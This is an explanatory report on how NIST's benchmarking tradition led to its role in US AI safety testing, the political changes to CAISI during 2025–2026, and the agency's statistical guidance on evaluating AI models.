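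Researchers disliked the method at first. One complained that it was "like being in first grade again", with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. They had lost some freedom, since DARPA now chose the problems and decided what counted as success. Some people in government were just as sceptical and repeated Pierce's joke that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure.

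Official testing spread anyway, mainly because it turned out to be useful to the researchers who had complained about it. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how researchers who had resented the tests began to test their own systems every hour. With a quick automatic score, they could try a small change, keep it if the score improved and try another. Some groups joined the tests without DARPA funding. In a 2011 talk (abstract in AAAS, 2011), Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, said he thought that what began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" had become a very effective way for researchers to share technical knowledge. He suspected that its most important effects were to help newcomers enter the field and to speed up communication.

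Speech data was hard to share at first. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* records that the agency started with magnetic tapes, which were often unreadable, then tried a hybrid system using videotapes, and eventually settled on CD-ROMs. The first disc was a prototype with 4,200 sentences from 420 people, and Pallett believed it was the first American use of CD-ROMs for speech data. A small research group could now work on the same recordings as BBN without making its own.

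### From speech to everything else

Once NIST had a way of testing speech recognisers, it extended the approach to other tasks. One of the first was text retrieval, which means finding the documents that answer a query. Researchers had shared small test collections since the 1960s, but according to NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations*, none held more than about 10,000 documents because collecting and labelling them was expensive. DARPA asked NIST for help in 1991, and the two agencies started the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992. NIST later tested speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, and machine translation, the subject of Pierce's first report. The speech tests also got harder. By 1998 systems had to transcribe three hours of broadcast news, and one test required them to finish in less than ten times the length of the recordings.

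The face recognition programme FERET began in 1993. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes FERET's organisers as saying that, before then, only a few developers had reported results on a common set of images, and none had met the goal of a standard test with separate training and test sets. Buyers and funders therefore had no sound way to compare the algorithms. FERET gave face recognition a common test, as NBS had done for speech six years earlier.

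NIST also influenced AI through data that others adapted. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs modified a NIST set of handwritten characters and released it as MNIST, short for "modified NIST". The task is to identify a digit from a small greyscale image. MNIST became one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, and the best systems now get about 99.87% of the digits right.

Benchmarking culture took longer to spread than these dates might suggest. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Many placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Older researchers remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no particular results and people judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before.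 One attributed much of the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Some missed the earlier willingness to take risks, while others thought benchmarks had rescued the field from methods that were elegant but didn't work.

Shared test data predates NIST and DARPA's work. Orr and Kang start their history with Bill Highleyman, a Bell Labs researcher who collected about 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people around 1960 and later offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. His data showed the value of a common test, because one published method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% was only 19.6% accurate on it. One of that method's inventors then trained it on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other ten, which was probably the first documented split between training and test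 data.

Benchmarks nonetheless drew little attention in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s, as Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Highleyman had the data and the method, but no funder required researchers to use them and no agency maintained them. DARPA later required researchers to use its benchmarks and NBS maintained them, which may be why their version lasted.

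Other researchers who adopted the method dropped some of its safeguards. Hardt writes that machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians recommend locking them away. Developers also began to score their own systems. When Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score yet on 30. Raji and colleagues object that people now use benchmarks to support claims about general abilities such as "language understanding". The common task method was meant for narrow, practical tasks like transcribing speech, where it is fairly clear what counts as success.

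When NIST took on AI safety testing in 2023, it was therefore dealing with a benchmark culture it had helped create. But the benchmarks were now often public tests of vaguely defined abilities, which developers ran on their own models. These tests frequently lacked the neutral tester and withheld data that NIST had provided.

### Measurement science or spending control?

DARPA's need to justify its spending arguably mattered most. DARPA paid for the work and set its terms. Pallett's 1993 *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* lists among NIST's plans further benchmark tests "as required by the DARPA Program Manager and Coordinating Committee". A measurement institute free to set its own terms would probably have wanted more than 100 sentences per condition, a stated uncertainty and its own scoring from the start.

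NBS had been interested in testing speech recognisers since at least 1983, but it began regular testing only when DARPA needed it. Orr and Kang explain this need with Porter's theory that numbers substitute for trust. After Pierce, neither the researchers' word nor a programme manager's impression was enough to get speech recognition funded, but a score from an outside agency was harder to dismiss.

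But DARPA's needs don't explain the form the tests took. Pallett and the laboratories he consulted were largely responsible for the fixed microphone, the rules for counting words and the careful choice of speakers, and he had published his model before the DARPA programme was properly under way. Pols (1991) describes a European project called SAM, which worked on speech "assessment, methodology and standardisation", and France later ran its own evaluation campaigns. SAM also had public money, so it doesn't show what metrologists would have done without a funder, but it does suggest that the idea of standardising speech tests didn't depend on Pierce or on DARPA's embarrassment.

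DARPA decided to hold tests, and NBS had a large say in how they worked. NBS was a natural choice because it had no commercial product to promote and already employed someone with a written procedure. Its staff presented their own speech research at the same March 1987 workshop, so it was not completely detached, but it was more neutral than BBN or CMU would have been.

The inheritance explanation, in its strict form, requires an accidental start, but giving the tests to a measurement laboratory was hardly an accident. Only the timing may have been accidental, since a funder with a credibility problem came looking for a neutral scorer less than two years after Pallett's paper appeared. Later events look more like ordinary path dependence. By 1991, when DARPA wanted a large test of text retrieval, NIST already had the staff, a working relationship with DARPA and four years' experience of running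 such tests, while another agency would have had to start from scratch.

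## Who decided that AI safety testing belonged at NIST, and has that decision held?

AI safety testing came to NIST through a series of decisions between 2019 and 2025, as two presidents, Congress and two commerce secretaries each added AI work to the agency's duties. Their orders and laws describe the tasks in detail but rarely explain why NIST should do them. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave an important part of the testing to other agencies, and by November it was unclear who was running the rest.

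### Standards and a statute, 2019–2020

The first step was about standards, and safety was a minor theme. Trump's February 2019 executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave NIST 180 days to plan how federal agencies should help develop technical standards for AI. The stated aim was to help new AI industries grow and existing industries adopt AI. NIST was the obvious choice because it already coordinated federal agencies' use of privately written standards. The order assigned guidance on regulating AI to the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

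Trump had asked for a plan covering standards "and related tools". When NIST published its plan that August, the tools included metrics, data sets, benchmarks and testbeds. This is weak evidence for the inheritance explanation. A measurement laboratory had answered a request about standards partly with measurement, but the order's wording allowed for such tools, and most AI researchers would have named the same ones.

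Congress went further in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The Act authorises NIST to support measurement research, benchmarks and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. It also gave the agency two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. With this Act, Congress came closest to deciding that AI measurement belonged at NIST, and it is the only decision in the series that a president can't reverse by executive order.

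The original House bill said there were too few standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems before and after people started using them. That is an argument for work on measurement, but it doesn't explain why NIST should do it. Committee jurisdiction may explain the choice. The bill came from the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, the National Science Foundation, the research side of the Department of Energy and the federal weather agency, and all four got AI work. The committee oversees few regulators, so it was unlikely to propose giving AI to one.

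### From a framework to a safety institute, 2021–2023

NIST held a workshop on AI measurement and evaluation in June 2021. The Act had authorised measurement research but hadn't required a workshop, so holding one was largely the agency's own choice.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which followed in January 2023, sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Only one of the four is measurement, and the voluntary format resembles NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework much more than anything its metrologists had produced. NIST had therefore brought to AI both a tradition of testing and a tradition of writing voluntary guidance for companies that don't want to be regulated. People who attribute all of NIST's AI work to its history with weights and measures tend to miss the tradition of voluntary guidance.

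President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first to give NIST work on catastrophic risks. It gave the agency 270 days to write guidelines on developing safe AI and on red-teaming. It also required NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main examples. Two days later in London, during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a safety institute, which the order had not mentioned. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set it up inside NIST.

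The timing suggests that speed mattered in the choice of NIST. Britain was launching its own AI safety institute that week, and NIST, already part of Raimondo's department, had AI staff, a legal mandate and a newly published risk framework. A new regulator would have needed an Act of Congress. This is an inference, since neither the order nor the announcement compares NIST with other possible hosts.

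The testing could have gone to other agencies. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and laboratories that handle classified work, and the same order told it to build tools for evaluating whether AI could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The order also required developers of the largest models to report on them to the government. The Department of Commerce assigned the collection of those reports to its export control bureau, which was used to enforcing rules, and left the voluntary testing at NIST.

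In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Two years later they introduced a bill to put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. That bill is the clearest evidence that voluntary testing at NIST was not the only option.

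### A new government keeps the testers, 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because it rested on the commerce secretary's authority, not on the order. In June a new secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), replacing "safety" in the name with "standards." The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science."

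Some of the duties changed along with the name. According to NIST's page on the centre, its staff are supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Lutnick also made CAISI the government's main contact for companies that want testing or research on frontier AI. But it continued to test models for dangerous capabilities and still depended on companies volunteering.

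In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 recommendations. In slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) counts over 25 that name the agency directly. CAISI received seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, sorts them into security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global AI competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. Measurement science is only one of the six headings, although several of the others also involve evaluation.

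Some items in the plan continue earlier NIST work. The plan called on NIST to consider turning an existing programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. It also called on NIST to support the science of evaluating AI models, publish guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

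Other items had little to do with measurement. NIST had to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework and help write security standards for AI data centres. CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. A metrologist could help design such a test, but the choice of what to measure is political.

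CAISI was then at the centre of the government's testing, and NIST described it in slides as the "central hub" for testing models across government. CAISI staff chaired a taskforce on national security risks whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, as the Defense Department was then called. CAISI's agreements with AI companies gave it access to models before and after release, and waived the terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards.

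### The reasons officials gave

| Decision | Who decided | Main reason given | Other bodies with related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards plan, February 2019 | President Trump | American leadership and new industries | Office of Management and Budget, on regulation |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Congress | Too few standards and benchmarks | National Science Foundation and Department of Energy, on research |
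| Measurement workshop, June 2021 | NIST | Need for better ways to evaluate AI | None with a formal role |
| Risk framework, January 2023 | Congress ordered it and NIST wrote it | Voluntary help with managing risk | Other public and private bodies, as collaborators |
| Executive order, October 2023 | President Biden | Safe and trustworthy AI | Department of Energy, on weapons-related threats |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Secretary Raimondo | Testing and guidance on AI safety | None in the announcement |
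| CAISI, June 2025 | Secretary Lutnick | Innovation and a single contact for industry | Security agencies, as partners |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House | Winning the AI race | Security agencies, on national security tests |

The best argument for choosing NIST is its long record of testing AI, but that record hardly features among these reasons. The 2020 Act comes closest because it explicitly authorises measurement research, and the Action Plan's deepfake item builds on a particular NIST programme. Otherwise, officials mostly described a need and assumed NIST would meet it.

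People outside the executive branch have been more explicit, usually when they wanted to protect or enlarge the centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a bigger centre modelled on NIST's success with encryption standards, which is a record in security guidance rather than metrology. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argues in a letter of 26 June 2026 that NIST's experts have become "a trusted resource" for leading American AI companies.

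Nearly every step is voluntary for the companies, although nobody gives NIST's lack of regulatory power as the reason for choosing it. Congress made the risk framework voluntary, and companies could refuse to have CAISI test their models. When the government wanted to compel companies to report, it used a different bureau. Political convenience explains this pattern better than any of the official reasons do. The pattern also fits an administration that wanted information before it made rules, although the Trump administration said in 2025 that it didn't want many rules.

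CAISI's staff gave another reason, speed, when they were recruiting. They described the centre as "a startup within government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington, and looked for software engineers, AI researchers and biosecurity experts, as well as experts in measurement and validation. That is a broader mix than a traditional measurement laboratory would need, and a sign that many of the centre's methods would come from people who had learned them elsewhere.

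### The security agencies take over cyber testing

CAISI still seemed to be gaining influence in early May 2026, when it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release (Fortune, 2026). But on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave other agencies the lead in assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

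Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The three agencies had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST's director.

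The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold. The order lists the officials to consult on that decision, and NIST's director isn't among them. In March, CAISI chaired a taskforce that included the NSA and CISA. Within about ten weeks, CAISI had become one of several bodies for those agencies to consult.

Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between the two men later that month. It also reports that Bessent had worried about what Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that is good at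 finding and exploiting software flaws, could do to the financial sector. That concern may be why he wanted a say in AI testing.

The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. When the White House introduced it as "Gold Eagle", CAISI was missing from the list of participating agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

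Trump moved leadership of cyber testing from NIST to other agencies and told them to build a benchmark. This counts against the view that governments emphasise evaluation because measurement laboratories happened to get the work. The order also explicitly rules out a licensing requirement, which fits the idea that governments test when they don't want to regulate. The inheritance explanation could still hold if, by 2026, NIST and CAISI had already taught the rest of the government to think of AI oversight as testing. A simpler possibility is that the NSA copied the AI industry, which had been using cyber benchmarks for years.

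The transfer was also limited to cyber capabilities. The order leaves out biology, chemistry, the general science of evaluation and most of CAISI's other tasks.

### What stopped and what continued

A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order was being implemented. CAISI was still expected to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

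The officials were worried about misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on which attacks a model can carry out may help attackers choose a model, and publishing the test questions would spoil them. But in its speech tests, NIST withheld only the data. It published the scoring rules and discussed the results openly. If both the test and the result are classified, outsiders cannot check either.

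Budd asked for publication to resume as far as possible. He said that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had warned businesses about security flaws in its models. Both evaluations he cites are of Chinese models, while CAISI's agreements with American developers provided for sharing results with them confidentially. At least in these examples, the public was losing reports on foreign competitors. It had never had a right to see what CAISI found in American models.

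The halt wasn't complete even for model reports. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out cyber operations. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes this assessment and also complains that CAISI had stopped publishing. The centre's web page lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but its title still uses the name CAISI, so it may be older than the halt.

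Khanna's main complaint was narrower. He cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had asked for such research, although the words "as appropriate" left publication to officials' discretion. Khanna also asked why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

The White House also kept the new testing framework secret after finalising it in August, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from Cairncross's office, another indication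 that NIST no longer controlled how the government tests frontier models.

CAISI could still publish guidance on how to test AI systems, but mostly not the results of its own tests. Before the halt, it had released draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and it was taking comments on them until the end of March. On 24 November 2026, more than five months after the instruction to stop publishing model reports, the centre issued draft guidance on evaluation methods.

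That division fits the inheritance explanation, under which methods should be harder to remove than the subjects of testing. Another possible explanation is that the White House had no reason to stop method guidance, since it embarrasses no company and reveals no secrets. The two explanations would predict different outcomes if officials wanted to drop a method that NIST's staff considered essential, but the 2026 dispute did not involve methods.

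### Three leaders in four months

The centre's leadership was unstable even before the June order. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he became director. Khanna writes that many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The government had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

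Chris Fall took over that month. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and later been an adviser in the Department of Commerce, but he was not a career NIST metrologist. He resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary. Khanna's letter mentions reports that the White House had forced him out.

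NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the centre. On paper, this brought the centre closer to the measurement laboratory than it had been under Burns or Fall. But his appointment was temporary. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still didn't have one in November.

By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one is little evidence about the centre itself, because Trump wanted the whole government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST retitled its general AI page, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence*, and last modified it on 30 September, a day after Trump met AI executives at the White House. The State Department ordered the same wording for emails, speeches,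 websites and job titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Legal language and historical records kept the old term.

A more important change was in who the staff answered to. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal and well before the June order.

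Kratsios served in the first Trump administration, as the host of CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) noted, and he was working on technology policy in the White House when Trump first assigned AI standards to NIST. So the move wouldn't necessarily put the centre under someone hostile to standards work.

In November the arrangement was still informal. An Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), cites two anonymous former officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Neither this story nor the October one establishes that the centre had legally left NIST, and Raman was still its acting director.

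According to the same story, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is less than 1% of NIST's total budget. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 budget, so the work had expanded to seventeen tasks with no obvious increase in funding.

### Independence or influence?

Critics of the White House's role worry that officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hopes that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" will make policy. Others told AP that a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

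NIST's history only partly supports the first argument. In the speech tests of the 1980s, NIST was neutral between the laboratories but not independent of the government, since DARPA set the terms. If the White House chooses which risks CAISI should study, it is doing roughly what DARPA did.

The more serious danger is that the centre might stop being neutral between companies. DARPA had no quarrel with Carnegie Mellon, but the officials would report to the White House of an administration that has been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the main developers whose models the government wants to test. If CAISI published a bad result for Anthropic, or withheld one for a competitor, many people would suspect politics even if the test was fair.

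NIST's work on encryption, which the Federation of American Scientists holds up as a model, also shows how quickly a close relationship with a security agency can damage trust in technical work that outsiders can't fully check. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door in a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it, and the agency's reputation recovered.

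The argument for influence has good evidence too, mostly from Britain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the UK institute, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers, yet seems to have more influence across its government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI.

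The British institute also has about eight times the money, which buys more testers and more time with each model, so that comparison doesn't show that access to the prime minister makes the difference. Nobody has reported that the White House offered CAISI a larger budget in return for closer supervision. Without more money, the centre could lose some of its independence and still be too small to matter much.

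Members of Congress seem to think the power lies outside the Commerce Department. Budd addressed his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied the commerce secretary. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, later wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had made his AI czar in October. They asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the cyber threats that AI creates, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

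NIST's legal position is stronger than the centre's. One commerce secretary created the centre and a later one reorganised it, both without an Act of Congress, so an administration could probably move most of its work again just as easily. The 2020 Act gives NIST the authority to study AI measurement and the duty to maintain the risk framework, and only Congress can remove them, though it can also leave them unfunded.

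## What does a measurement-science agenda for AI contain, and where do its ideas come from?

NIST's fullest account of what it wants to learn about measuring AI is a CAISI blog post in which Keller and colleagues list 21 open questions and invite replies. NIST has since drafted guidance on several of the questions and started a testing programme that resembles the speech tests of the 1980s. It presents this work as measurement science, although many of the methods come from psychology, medicine and machine learning.

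### CAISI's open questions

Eleven of the questions concern validity, or whether a test supports the claims that people base on it. For example, Keller and colleagues ask how to define a vague idea such as productivity so that evaluators can measure it in different lines of work. A company that says an AI system makes its programmers more productive could mean that they write more code, finish more features or spend fewer hours on each, and a system that improves one of these may worsen another.

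They also ask how well evaluations before release predict what a system does afterwards. This may be the most important question on the list for a government, because officials test unreleased models to learn what will happen once the public has them. More careful scoring won't help with that if the results predict little.

Researchers rely heavily on benchmarks but have few guidelines for building good ones. Keller and colleagues ask how an outsider can judge a benchmark's quality from public information, how much results depend on the choice of prompt, and whether publishing a benchmark limits its future use.

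The last validity questions are about new instruments. Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning, inspect the activity inside its network, or have a second large language model (LLM) mark its answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". A metrologist would want to calibrate the judge against trusted human markers. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model that is right 20% of the time would then score 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 86.5%. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can correct for them, unless they differ between the models being marked.

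Six questions concern what to conclude from a result. Evaluators need ways to reconcile benchmarks that disagree, and to compare many models without mistaking chance differences for real ones. Ranking 22 models means comparing 231 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 95% confidence level. Keller and colleagues also complain that developers and researchers often leave out details that readers need to judge whether a measurement is valid.

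The remaining four questions are about measurement in the field, which Keller and colleagues think evaluators often neglect. They want experiments that show how AI changes real outcomes over time and how much difference safeguards make. They also want methods for following long exchanges between people and AI systems and for consulting users, subject experts and the public.

NIST has made less progress on monitoring AI after release and assessing its real-world effects. According to NIST, its report AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe current practices and problems in monitoring, so it does more to describe these problems than to solve them. In August 2026 NIST also announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI's real-world effects that evaluators can adapt to different applications.

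### Advice for people who run benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests that software can run and score automatically, and is written mainly for technical staff at companies and other organisations that evaluate AI. NIST divides the advice into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

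To apply these stages, a hospital that wants an AI system to summarise patients' notes might first decide what it needs to know, such as how often a summary omits a drug allergy, and look for a benchmark that tests that. A general reading test would be easier to find but would measure something else. The hospital would then run every system with the same instructions and computing limits. Finally, it would report the scores with their uncertainty and enough detail for another hospital to repeat the test.

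NIST says benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It also asked for comments on when other kinds of evaluation work better.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) comes from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It presents their findings as directly relevant to the draft. Reliability matters a great deal for agents because one mistake can spoil every later step. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 67% of the time. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI safety institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents.

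The practices in AI 800-2 draw on CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. The guidance therefore probably includes some of what companies already do, as the common-source explanation would predict.

The first document in the series, AI 800-1 (U.S. AI Safety Institute, *Guidelines*, 2024), is about how developers should manage the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. The next two, published under the Trump administration, are about benchmarks and statistics. This shift to measurement fits political convenience at least as well as inheritance from the measurement-science tradition, since advice on calculating a score is less demanding for a company than advice on which dangers to control.

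### Two models and 200 questions

Evaluators usually report one accuracy figure per benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions asked, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The main practical lesson of AI 800-3, written by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), is that the two quantities need different calculations.

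Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. The first gets 124 right (62%) and the second gets 136 right (68%). Is the second model better?

The simplest method treats the scores as if each model had faced its own random sample of questions. The 95% interval for the gap then extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 0.093

The gap is 6 points give or take 9.3, so it could easily be zero.

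This method wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores and affects the gap less. Suppose both models get 106 questions right and 46 wrong. Only the second model gets another 30 right, and only the first gets the last 18. Paired question by question, the figure becomes:

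1.96 × √(30 + 18 − (30 − 18)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.067

The interval now runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, which still includes zero. If the same pattern continued, just over 250 questions would be enough to exclude zero, compared with about 485 without pairing.

Both calculations are about generalised accuracy. The answer changes if the claim concerns only these 200 questions, perhaps because they cover every task a customer needs. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second model is exactly 6 points better, with no sampling error, because nobody is generalising from a sample.

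However, many models' answers vary between runs. Suppose each model is always right or always wrong on each of 190 questions, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other ten right. With one run per model, the interval for the gap on these 200 questions is about ±2.2 points, so a 6-point lead is good evidence that the leading model does better on them. With ten runs per model, the interval shrinks to about ±0.7 points. For the wider skill, ten runs only narrow the paired interval from ±6.7 to about ±6.4 points, because they repeat the same 200 questions.

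The same thing happens with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It also found that the simple formula, which divides the spread of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals for benchmark accuracy that are too wide, so an evaluator who uses it may miss a real difference on the benchmark.

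### What the statistical model adds

AI 800-3 also recommends a technique called a generalised linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The statistician treats the questions as draws from a larger population and estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the models' answers.

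NIST tried the technique on results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The technique relies on more assumptions than simple averaging, but it also provides ways to check some of them.

The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty ratings that the question writers had assigned. NIST leaves open whether this is because different things are hard for people and AI models or because the writers misjudged their own questions.

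The technique can also separate two kinds of failure that an average score doesn't distinguish. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On Formal Fallacies, they were more likely to get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more on Formal Fallacies than on the table problems.

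### Trials with people

A model's score doesn't show uplift, the amount by which AI raises people's performance. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) set out draft practices for evaluating it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

The government now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), but the legal definition has barely changed. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, so the term covers much weaker systems than the name implies.

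Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they assign people at random to work with or without AI on the same task and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on clinical science, psychology, economics and software engineering, where researchers have run such trials for years. It adopts a 2002 framework with four kinds of validity and adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

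A hypothetical trial illustrates the four kinds. One hundred novices attempt a laboratory procedure, half with an AI model and half with only a search engine. Twenty people in the AI group succeed, compared with twelve in the search-engine group.

- **Statistical validity:** The gap is 16 points give or take 18, so there were too few people to show that the AI helped.
- **Internal validity:** If some people in the search-engine group secretly used AI, the trial would understate its effect.
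- **Construct validity:** Completing this procedure may be a poor stand-in for the dangerous skill that officials are worried about.
- **External validity:** Trained biologists might gain more than novices, or less, and so might people using next year's model.

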